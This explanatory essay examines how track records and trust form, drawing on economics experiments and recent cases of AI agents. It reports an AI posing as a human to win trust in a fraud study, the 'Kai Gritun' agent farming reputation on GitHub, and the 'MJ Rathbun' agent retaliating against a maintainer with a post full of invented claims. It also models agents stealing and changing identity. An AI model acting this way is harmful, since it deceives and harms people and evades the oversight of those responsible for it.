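Buyers on the auction site eBay usually pay a stranger and wait for the goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment on how much a seller's record matters to them, run with an established postcard dealer who had over 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. The dealer sorted vintage postcards into 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names with no record. He gave every buyer the same service.

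The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. After accounting for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about a dollar on a lot with the average starting price of $13. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 18%. The new names each gathered between 5 and 17 positive ratings over the 12 weeks, but there was no clear sign that the gap narrowed as their ratings accumulated.

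The researchers then arranged for three of the new names to receive one or two complaints that an item was not as described. In 35 further pairs of lots, these names did no worse than new names without complaints. This result is odd if buyers reason like the merchant in a simple Bayesian model, who gives up on a newcomer after one failure. Perhaps few buyers clicked through to read the comments, or 35 pairs were too few to reveal a difference.

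So a stranger could sell more than half of his goods at a small discount, starting in the first week. But his buyers risked only about $13 each. He also had the expertise to describe a postcard, which many new sellers would lack.

A missing track record can do much more harm in the job market. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) ran an experiment on oDesk, a website where employers hired remote workers. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and gave each a public rating from one to five based on their work.

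Pallais hired some applicants who had never had a job on the site and gave them a rating with a typical, uninformative comment. In the next two months, 30% of them found more work there, compared with 12% of similar applicants who were not hired. Average earnings were $27 for those hired and $10 for those not hired. One more ordinary rating had no clear benefit for people who already had a record. This fits the models, in which early evidence changes people's minds most.

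At first, other employers could see that Pallais had hired these people but not how she had rated them, and the workers did no better than those she had not hired. Their prospects improved as soon as the ratings appeared. For some workers, Pallais also wrote a detailed comment that included whether they had met the deadline. For workers with good ratings, revealing that they had met it raised their earnings over two months by $24, and revealing that they had missed it lowered their earnings by $35.

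Pallais argues that nobody had hired these people earlier because the first employer pays for information that other employers get free. Each hire cost her $16.64 on average, and rival employers could then read the worker's rating. A newcomer may therefore wait a long time for a first job, even if ten hours of work would be enough to prove their ability. Even after Pallais hired them, 70% of the inexperienced workers with ordinary ratings found no other job on the site within two months.

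### A week with a hidden AI

Timothy B. Lee's objection that an AI "starts off with no friends" is about personal trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes an experiment that tested how quickly an AI could win such trust by pretending to be human. The paper studies romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text message and then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment.

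The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people for seven days, but one of the two was an AI posing as a person. The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The volunteers then answered standard questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

Volunteers gave the AI higher overall trust scores, and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner. The AI's advantage was greatest in emotional trust. It also scored higher for reliability, but that difference could be due to chance. Several volunteers described the AI as a good listener, and they sent it most of their messages.

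The percentages come from 22 people, so 46% is about ten people and 18% is about four. Another ten enrolled but dropped out, mostly because of the time the study took. The AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app.

The human partners were also beginners, with six hours of training, and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs at a university. A real fraudster may have months of practice, and Gressel and colleagues accept that an experienced one would probably have done better. The AI's advantage over these partners may owe a good deal to its patience and constant attention, which software can easily sustain but which would tire somebody with other work to do. This is still useful to a fraudster or lobbyist who would otherwise have to pay people for that attention.

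The minimum contact was less than two hours over the week, though many volunteers chatted for longer. Hall's casual friends needed 40 to 60 hours. The volunteers had to reply, so we can learn little from the study about whether a stranger would answer an unexpected message. It does suggest that an AI can win some personal trust within a week without a real history, as long as people believe the one it gives them.

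The volunteers had placed that trust in a person who did not exist. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which. Some had been suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them had dismissed their suspicions. One volunteer wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers did not measure how much the volunteers still trusted this partner after learning it was an AI.

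### When people know it is an AI

The best-known early evidence that disclosure matters comes from Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019). People played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in Friedman and Resnick's model, where each player gains by cheating but both are better off if neither does. A computer program was better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but only when they thought it was human. The program predated modern language models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

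Later studies found similar effects with language models. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), when Dvorak and colleagues told people that the other player in several economic games was GPT, OpenAI's language model, they became less generous and cooperative across the games. This pattern is usually called the "machine penalty".

Distrust is not the only reason people cooperate less with AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites games in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. An AI could therefore have an excellent reputation while people feel little obligation to it.

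Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation would change this. Between March and June 2026, 234 people at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Most played against GPT-5.2 and were told it was an AI. They cooperated with it in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, 84% when they could chat for up to three minutes before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round.

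Another group chatted with a human partner before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the AI, though by the last three games the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. So once people could talk with their partner, there was no sign that they cooperated less with a machine than with a human.

The comparison with humans is imperfect. People had 120 seconds for each chat with the AI but 40 with another person, because the AI took longer to reply. The two groups also played at different universities. Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which people played each other without chatting, so they could not check whether there was a machine penalty for the chat to remove.

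The AI may have done well because it was predictable. It began at least nine games in ten by cooperating and rarely cheated first. Among people who chatted before every round, an estimated 40% cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% with a human partner. With a human, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move. These estimates are uncertain because cooperation broke down in so few games, but they suggest that some people stopped checking whether the AI was cooperating.

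People also feel close to an AI when they know it is one, though somewhat less so. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) gave 492 German students a 15-minute written version of Aron's procedure. Each student exchanged answers with a partner whose answers came from either a person or PaLM 2, an early Google model. When the questions were personal and students believed they were writing to a person, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than to real people (3.85). The AI's answers revealed more about its invented self, which seems to have made students feel closer to it.

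Other students were told at the start that their partner was an AI. Their closeness averaged 3.72, compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human. Some of the students told they had an AI partner were reading a person's answers, and the researchers found no evidence that the label mattered less for them. The label itself therefore seems to reduce closeness. But closeness still rose by about one point over the 15 minutes with the AI label, compared with 1.2 points with the human label.

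Kleinert and colleagues prepared all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner responded to what a student had written. The model was also far weaker than those of 2026. This suggests that a current AI could do better if it could respond to each student, although the penalty for being labelled as AI might not shrink.

### Attachment to companions

Unlike strangers in a laboratory, who have little reason to care about their partner, users of AI companions usually do care. These companions are chatbots that people treat as friends or romantic partners, and users generally know that they are talking to software.

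Psychologists use "attachment" for a person's bond with someone they turn to for safety. The usual signs are wanting to be near them, seeking comfort from them, feeling more confident because of them and being distressed by separation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) concludes from scattered earlier findings that all four signs appear among users of AI companions. People can also become attached to pets, celebrities and objects, especially if the people close to them have failed to make them feel safe. AI companions are unusual because users also want to look after them. This partly answers the worry that nobody could owe an AI anything, since people often make sacrifices for those they look after, whether or not they owe them anything.

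Constant availability probably helps. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that companions are available at any hour for little or no money, and that users often find them emotionally and practically reliable. Somebody who talked to one for an hour a day would pass Hall's 200 hours in under seven months. A companion service can give that much time to everyone who signs up, while few people could give it to more than a handful of friends.

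These habits can last. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether and 331 still used them. The true share of quitters could be quite different, because almost two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. Those who continued may also have changed to another character or service, so their continued use may not reflect loyalty to a particular one.

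The same study found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. If so, attached users may have fewer friends who could warn them about a bad request. Like the Medici's followers, they also have few ways to compare their experiences with one another. Whether a companion could gain power from this depends on what users would do for it, which their affection only roughly predicts.

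### Small favours and large risks

Someone who installs an app for a friend loses a minute or two. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a player who cooperated with someone who cheated earned £1.36 less than they would have by cheating, and only if that game was chosen for payment. A careful person who started with £1.36 at stake and raised the amount by 10% a week would need nearly two years to reach £10,000.

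Many people are less careful. Victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars after weeks or months of messaging someone they have never met. People can therefore quickly come to trust a stranger with very large sums, at least when they think the stranger is human and rich.

The gangs assign different people to win a victim's affection and to get the money. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them trafficked and forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. Senior specialists then took over to ask for money. Gang members commonly used language models to translate and draft messages, but the researchers heard of no gang that had left a whole friendship to an AI. Interviewees said bosses considered the final stage too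 important to automate.

There is less evidence about people knowingly risking money on an AI. Kleinert and colleagues included a game in which students could send money to their partner and hope to get more back, but nearly half sent the maximum, so the researchers could not use it to compare partners. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a more useful experiment by Erlei on markets where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a mechanic usually does. Customers trusted AI experts less than human ones when they could not see the AI's goal. When the goal was visible, honest human experts who let an AI make their choices could win business from selfish rivals. Customers in such markets apparently care a good deal about whose interests the AI serves, and they do not learn this from pleasant conversation.

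Secrets may be easier for an AI to get than money. Someone might tell a chatbot about an affair without much trust in its discretion, because it doesn't know their spouse. But not everybody is more open with an AI. Kleinert and colleagues found that students wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was one. A better test of trust would be whether people share secrets that could hurt them if the company behind the chatbot read them, or secrets that belong to an employer or a government.

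Authority is harder still to study in an experiment, because people who give it up may not be able to take it back. A student who regrets cooperating with GPT-5.2 can cheat in the next round, but a minister who lets an adviser choose the candidates for a senior post may have to live with the choice for years. The minister will also have to defend it to colleagues who have never spoken to the adviser. An AI adviser might win the minister over in a week, but those colleagues would want to know what it had done before.

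## Whether an AI agent can build a track record of its own

The minister's colleagues could call people to find out what a human adviser had done before, but to check an AI adviser's past work, they would first have to decide what counts as the same adviser.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out whole tasks with little supervision, keeps a company's books for a year without a mistake. The credit may belong to the underlying language model, which thousands of other agents also use, or only to the version of that model in service that year. It may also belong to this one running copy, which has built up notes on the company's suppliers. Outsiders probably see only an account name. The account also has an operator, the person or firm that wrote the agent's instructions and can switch it off.

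A human bookkeeper's name, skill and memory belong to one person, but an operator can separate an AI agent's. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how this works in OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents that spread quickly in early 2026. At the start of every session, an OpenClaw agent reads a text file called SOUL.md, which sets out its personality, values and style of communication. If the operator keeps the agent's files but switches the model, the agent has its old name and memories but perhaps not its old competence. The operator can also copy the files, which creates two agents with an equal claim to the same past.

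People use a track record to predict what someone will do and, because a good record can be lost, to give them a reason to behave well. A record predicts an AI agent's behaviour best if it is tied to whatever produces that behaviour, mostly the model and its instructions. It deters bad behaviour best if it is tied to whoever can change the behaviour and would suffer from a bad reputation, usually the operator. A record tied to an account name may do neither if the model and the operator behind the account can both change without anyone noticing.

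### Copies and updates

If a thousand copies of an agent each finish one job a day, together they complete as many jobs in a day as one person working at the same pace would in nearly three years. If somebody collects the results under one name, the agent could have a long record within a week, and a copy that started this morning could share in it.

One copy's record is evidence about the others only because the copies are alike, so one copy's failure also damages the reputation of the rest. When a junior accountant loses a client's files, the firm can dismiss the junior, and its other clients may reasonably stay. But if one copy of an AI agent deletes a client's files, the other clients are still relying on what is, in effect, the same accountant. They have little to worry about if the fault lies in that copy's instructions, but they usually can't tell whether it does.

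The developer can release an update that fixes the fault, but customers then have less reason to rely on the agent's past successes. Suppose a merchant starts out 10% sure that any newcomer is reliable. Because unreliable newcomers still deliver 80% of the time, he needs to see 24 successes to become 95% sure. He has just reached 95% with an agent when its developer updates it. He thinks there is an 80% chance that the update did not change the agent's reliability, and a 20% chance that he is in effect dealing with a newcomer. His confidence falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%, and he needs eight more successes to get back to 95%.

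An agent that fixes software may finish eight jobs in a morning, but eight jobs are a much bigger obstacle for one that gives advice on pensions or foreign policy. If it takes two years to find out whether the advice was good, and the developer releases a new version every few months, the record always describes a version that has already been replaced.

### Kai Gritun's first two weeks

Open-source software is a good place to watch agents try to build a track record, because anyone can offer to improve the code and the results are public. Much of the work happens on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A contributor proposes a change, called a "pull request", and the project's maintainers, often volunteers, either merge it into the code or decline it.

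In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent. It mentioned at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw and offered to "start small to prove quality", much as Watson's model of cautious partners would recommend. Lawson also works for Socket, a software security company, which investigated the sender. Sarah Gooding's report for Socket, *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, found that the agent had opened 103 pull requests across 95 projects within two weeks of its GitHub account being created. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) dates the account to 1 February and reports that 22 of the projects, including widely used programming tools, had accepted some of its work.

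It is unclear how much a person directed this. The agent claimed in its own email to be autonomous, and CSO Online names no operator. But the agent also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, and a person presumably expected to receive the money. Its GitHub profile did not identify it as an AI, so some maintainers may have thought they were helping a keen beginner.

Socket calls this "reputation farming" and warns that an agent could quickly turn such trust into influence or revenue. By comparison, the attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a common compression tool, in 2024 had spent years winning its maintainer's trust.

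The comparison makes Kai Gritun look more successful than it was. The XZ attacker gained the ability to put harmful code into the software, whereas Kai Gritun's code was read and approved by other people. A maintainer who reads every line before merging it hardly has to trust the author. CSO Online describes no project that let the agent approve changes itself, and no customer who hired it. When it cited its record to Lawson, his company ran a background check and published a warning. A reviewer who has seen five sound changes from the same account may skim the sixth, but CSO Online counts only 23 accepted changes across the 22 projects, or about one each. After two weeks, the agent was probably not very familiar to reviewers on any of them.

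### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Another agent did worse that month when it tried to contribute to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project required a human who understood the change to stand behind any new code. When an account called "MJ Rathbun" proposed a small speed improvement, Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work that suits beginners.

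Shambaugh's decision had little to do with MJ Rathbun's own record. He was applying a rule prompted by other agents' bad work, so he judged MJ Rathbun by the reputation of AI agents as a group before it had established its own.

Hours later, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. The agent, which had no standing with the project, was trying to reduce Shambaugh's. It later published an apology, and then kept offering code to other projects.

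The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They described the agent as a kind of "social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software, according to a later post on The Shamblog. They said they usually sent it replies of five to ten words, had not ordered the attack and had not read the post before it went up. Afterwards they told the agent to act more professionally. They had also switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

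The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh's own estimate is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an AI. The operator is anonymous, which makes the operator's account very hard to check.

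It is hard to say whose record the attack belongs to, because several models ran behind the account, the agent may have gradually rewritten the file, and the person who could have stopped the agent at any time stayed anonymous. The blame fell on the account, which is no longer active.

Shambaugh compares this with what happened when Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story. A reporter used AI while preparing the article, which attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. The site retracted it, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 readers commented on the site's statement. Both the site and the reporter had reputations to protect. An agent, Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog, is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated", so a bad reputation constrains it much less.

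### When it pays to cash in a reputation

Friedman and Resnick showed that reputation is weaker among people when new names are easy to get. Gatta and colleagues ask when an agent that can start again under a new name would choose to give up a good one. In their model, a reputation has a level, meaning how good the agent's ratings are, and a maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them, each measured from 0 to 1. In the version they simulate, the business an agent attracts is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of only 0.04 gets a fifth of the business it would get with a maturity of 1.

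At each dealing, the agent can serve its clients honestly for a fee, or steal what it can and start again under a new name. In this example, the fee is 6% and a thief can keep 70% of what clients entrust to it, as in the simulations. The example also assumes that each dealing is worth 10% less to the agent than the one before and, for simplicity, ignores any change in its reputation while it stays honest.

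If clients entrust the agent with £1,000 at a time, honest work is worth £60 now and a little less each time after that, for a total of £600. Theft brings in £700, but the agent must then spend £50 on a new identity, and the small honest business it can do afterwards is worth about £5. Theft is therefore worth about £655 in total, so the agent steals. If clients entrust it with only £100 at a time, honest work is worth £60 in total and theft about £25, so it stays honest. Theft becomes the more profitable choice when clients entrust the agent with more than about £446 at a time.

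The agent's honest earnings and its opportunities for theft both grow with its reputation. Whether a better reputation makes it more tempted or less depends on which grows faster. Without any deposit, temptation rises with reputation if:

θ × (1 − β) > f

where θ is the share the agent can steal, f is its fee, and β is what the next dealing is worth to it compared with this one. Here, 0.7 × 0.1 is 0.07, which is more than 0.06. If the agent lost only 5% of the value by waiting, the left side would be 0.035, and a better reputation would make it more honest. A client who sees a long and spotless record therefore cannot assume that the agent has too much to lose. It may have only just become worth robbing people.

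How long the agent stays honest depends heavily on the cost of starting again. If that cost rises from £50 to £100, the agent stays honest until clients entrust it with about £946. If starting again is free, the agent is never honest, because even a beginner with £10 of business can steal £7, change its name and do it again. Gatta and colleagues also found that agents generally cheat in more situations if they can keep the old identity and part of its record after being caught.

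A stake, which is a deposit the agent loses if it cheats, can also make honesty more profitable than theft. Suppose the agent must deposit £100 for every £1,000 of business, and tying up the money costs it £3 per dealing. Theft is then worth £555 and honesty £570, so the agent stays honest. But stakes also make honest work less profitable, and in the model higher stakes lead agents to put less effort into quality.

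Speed can strengthen or weaken an agent's reason to stay honest. If clients come ten times as often, the agent loses only about 1% by waiting for the next one, and honest work at £1,000 a time is worth around £6,000. A busy agent therefore has much more reason to protect its reputation than an idle one. But if speed also lets the agent rebuild its reputation within days of a theft, it has less to lose by stealing.

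The model assumes an agent, or an operator, that weighs gains against losses. MJ Rathbun does not seem to have gained anything from attacking Shambaugh. If its operator's account is right, the agent had a public name and a growing record, but neither restrained it because its instructions gave it little reason to protect them. Making a new identity harder to obtain would not have helped with that, though it might have made the operator more attentive.

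### Registries for agents

Some developers want to give agents a more durable identity. The best-known proposal is ERC-8004, a standard put forward in August 2025 for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Gatta and colleagues describe three registries in the standard. An identity registry gives each agent a token, linked to a description of what the agent does and to the blockchain address that controls it. A reputation registry holds public feedback from clients but does not combine the ratings into an official score. A validation registry holds further evidence, such as a cryptographic proof about the agent's work.

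This makes a record harder to alter, but an owner can still abandon it and register a new agent. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's identity within the system from its economic identity, the person or company that answers for it. ERC-8004 supplies only the first, so the new entry need not reveal who owned the old one. An owner can normally sell this type of token too, so an agent's good reputation could pass to a buyer whom its past clients have never met.

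Even with an accurate registry, clients would still have to decide whether to trust an agent with a particular job. Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish public reputation from private trust, and the two can easily differ. Two companies may read the same list of 500 successful jobs, and one may let the agent sort its invoices while the other refuses to let it handle payroll, because the second company has more to lose.

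*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes separate records for separate kinds of work, with more weight on thoroughly checked successes. In its example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, as measured by automated tests. A newer agent has done only 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, but human experts reviewed them. A client who needs an audit of software that handles $10 million should prefer the newer agent, although a single overall score would probably favour the older one.

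Neither paper reports how many agents have joined a registry or whether a good entry brings them work. Chishti and colleagues have not yet tried out their design, and they list how a new agent gets its first job as an open question. Gatta and colleagues have not compared their model with data from real markets, which they leave to later research.

### Fast work and slow checking

An agent can speed up its own work but not a maintainer's review of it. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes volunteers with inboxes full of AI-written security reports that lack detail and often identify no real flaw. Each report takes time to rule out, so more output can make maintainers less willing to look at the next agent's work, however good it is. Automated tests would remove this bottleneck, but they are the weaker kind of evidence in Chishti and colleagues'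 scheme, so the fastest-growing track records will often deserve the least weight.

A list of accepted contributions also means less when everyone has one. Willison notes that merged pull requests on GitHub tripled in less than a year, to 220 million a month in 2026. In Spence's model, a signal is informative only if sending it is harder or more expensive for the people it is meant to screen out. A small bug fix used to take a programmer an evening, which put off most people with no real interest in the project. Kai Gritun offered 103 changes in a fortnight, probably with very little effort or expense for whoever ran it.

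Projects can respond by asking for evidence that is harder to produce quickly. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* reports that monthly pull requests rose from about 44 in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and maintains software for using them, considered accepting work only from older accounts or from people with earlier merged contributions, but worried that this would shut out newcomers, human or not. Kai Gritun could have met a requirement for earlier contributions within two weeks, but it had no way to make its account older. An operator could still prepare for an age requirement by opening accounts now and leaving them to age.

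So far, agents have used their speed to get people to consider their work and to win some small jobs, mostly where someone checks the work before relying on it. That is more than one would expect from the argument that standing takes time, and it may be enough for an agent that only wants to sell its services. But it gives agents far less standing than the XZ attacker had, let alone the minister's adviser. An agent backed by a well-known company might not need to start with small jobs.

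## Trust that AI systems inherit from their makers and platforms

When a well-known company adds an AI assistant to its email program, some customers let it read their email right away. The assistant has done nothing for them yet, but they have used the company's programs for years and expect this one to be much like the others. In contrast, Kai Gritun had a short track record but no known company behind it, and it was given a background check.

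### How trust passes to something new

Business researchers call this trust transfer. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction* (Stewart and Zhang, 2002) defines it as basing initial trust in something unknown on its relationship with something already trusted. People who think two organisations belong together tend to form a single impression of both and interpret what they learn later to fit it. The closer the connection seems, the more trust should transfer.

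The early experiments used websites. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, found that a link from one site to another made people more likely to think that the two organisations were similar and did business together. These impressions raised their trust in the second site. A picture of a building, which suggested that the company had a physical shop, also made people more willing to buy.

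Stewart and Zhang asked people to shop for a laptop. Some went from a computing magazine's website, which readers tended to trust, to a seller they had never heard of. In a pretest with 114 people, a link between the two sites made them seem more involved with each other, and a link labelled "partner" did so more than one labelled "advertiser". The effect on sales would probably have been small. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient was 0.21 for the effect of perceived involvement on trust and 0.29 for the effect of trust on the intention to buy. If these are standardised, as such figures usually are, a large rise in perceived involvement (one standard deviation) would raise the intention to buy by only about 0.06 of a standard deviation through trust. The participants also didn't have to spend their own money.

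A brand is a much stronger connection than a link, since the same company answers for both products. But a name can be sold, and economists have studied what happens then. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that summarises their record, and whose clients cannot see when a name is sold. Names with good records then have a price, and bad firms buy some of them. Part of the reason is that if only good firms bought good names, clients would trust those names enough to put failures down to bad luck, so a bad firm could buy one too and hardly suffer for its poor work. In the model of *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so clients do learn about a new owner, but only after it has begun to serve them.

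AI companies rarely sell their names, but they often change the products they offer under them. A search engine that used to list websites may now answer the question itself, under the same name and in the same search box. Its users learned over many years that the lists were useful, and they may extend that trust to the answers. They can often spot a bad list at a glance, but they may miss a wrong answer because it can look exactly like a right one.

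### Sharing credit and blame

People also judge a company's products by one another. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains that outsiders judge a member of a group partly by the group's past because they see the member's own track record only imperfectly.

Suppose 90% of one company's past products were reliable, and 50% of another's were. Each company releases an AI assistant, and a reviewer who is right 70% of the time tests both. A bad review lowers buyers' confidence in the first company's assistant from 90% to 79%, while a good review raises their confidence in the second company's from 50% to 70%. Buyers therefore still prefer the assistant with the bad review. If the reviewer were right 95% of the time, the same reviews would leave their confidence at 32% and 95%, and they would strongly prefer the second company's assistant. A brand therefore matters most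 for work that is hard to check, which includes much of what people ask AI systems to do.

A group's bad reputation can last a long time. In Tirole's model, new members of a group can suffer for what its older members did. A newcomer whom everyone will distrust anyway has less to gain from behaving well, which helps keep the group's reputation bad. *Sustaining Group Reputation* describes a laboratory version in which people knew only which group their trading partners belonged to. When members could share information about their dealings, a group's early conduct affected how well it did later.

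Sharing a name may also make people more careful. Neeman, Oery and Yu accept in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* that a firm with a shared brand may leave the hard work to the others. But they point out that even the best shared reputation is weaker than the best individual one, which can help because a nearly perfect reputation is the easiest to abuse. A company with one name on its email, maps and AI assistant has a lot to lose if the assistant misbehaves, so customers have some reason to trust the assistant. They are relying on the company's fear for its other products, whatever the assistant might be inclined to do.

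### From a brand name to a payroll file

Trust in an AI system often passes through several organisations before it reaches the user. For example, a respected developer might release a model, which a software company builds into an office program and an employer installs for all its staff. An accountant finds the assistant beside her spreadsheet and gives it the payroll file, assuming that her employer has checked the assistant. Her employer accepted it because the software company already stores all the employer's documents, and the software company relied mainly on the developer's tests. Each of them has a sensible reason, but all of them may be depending on the same tests. Those tests may never have included a payroll, whereas an airline tests its captains at flying before co-pilots have to trust them.

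Surveys suggest that many people go through these steps without much trust in AI itself. In late 2024 and early 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so roughly a fifth or more of the sample used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

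Programmers showed a similar gap. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year before. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

These answers are less contradictory than they look. A question about trusting AI in general probably makes people think of the worst it could do, while using it may only mean asking for a polite way to decline an invitation. Programmers can also test the code it writes, and some employees use AI because their employer requires it. I find it harder to explain away the 66% who relied on output they had not evaluated. They were depending on the system, whatever they said about trust, and the surveys cannot show how much of that was due to the name on the product.

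### Albania's virtual minister

Governments can go further and give an AI system a title. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented "Diella" as the world's first virtual minister. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

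DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet listed 16 members, and Diella was not among them. Rama himself was responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". A few days later, the government showed parliament a video in which the avatar, in traditional dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members walked out. DW found no evidence at the time that the system had any real part in decisions.

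Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees on the "virtual minister" Diella, arguing that the president had created a ministerial structure with no basis in law. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the decision, which holds that the use of a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports the full reasoning, which the court gave a month later. The court called Diella an instrument for processing data in public procurement, with no legal capacity and no rights of its own. It found that the rules on who may become a minister did not apply, because Diella was not a minister.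 Two judges would have struck the provisions down.

The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), largely because the court found that they had given Diella nothing. The opposition lost the case, although the court accepted much of its argument.

Diella's practical role is also still mostly a plan. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. The government says people will continue to make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set next autumn as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. *Albania Makes History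 with AI Cabinet Member*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a design in which a human expert reviews each of Diella's recommendations before it becomes official. Rama has since announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", as 24 Orë reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

Diella's title of minister brought it recognition. In February 2026, it won a government innovation award at a summit in Dubai, from more than 1,500 entries. Shehu noted that month in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) that Diella was still a chatbot.

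By then, AKSHI, the agency that made Diella, was under investigation for corruption. In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials there. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, though by August 2026 they had indicted nobody. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, but the media scholar Mark Marku told Shehu that the allegations inevitably affect the system's credibility. Marku offered no polling to support this, but Tirole's theory would predict it, because Albanians have seen almost none of Diella's work on tenders and have little besides its maker's reputation to judge it by.

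Diella also got its face and voice from the actor Anila Bisha. She says she agreed in December 2024 to lend them to the chatbot for a year, and that nobody told her it would become a minister. She is suing for €1 million, and the government denies any misuse. Bisha says strangers now address her as "Minister Diella". Stewart and Zhang had wondered whether being linked to something unfamiliar might change how people see a party they already know, and in Bisha's case it apparently did.

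### Between people and information

Rama's plans would give Diella some influence even if officials make every decision. Companies bidding for public contracts now have to collect documents from various offices. Under the new system, Diella would keep a virtual file on each company, with information from more than 40 public registers. This could save bidders a great deal of work, but officials would then see each bidder mainly through its file. If the file omitted a licence or put a late tax payment at the top, the company might lose the contract even though no official meant to treat it unfairly.

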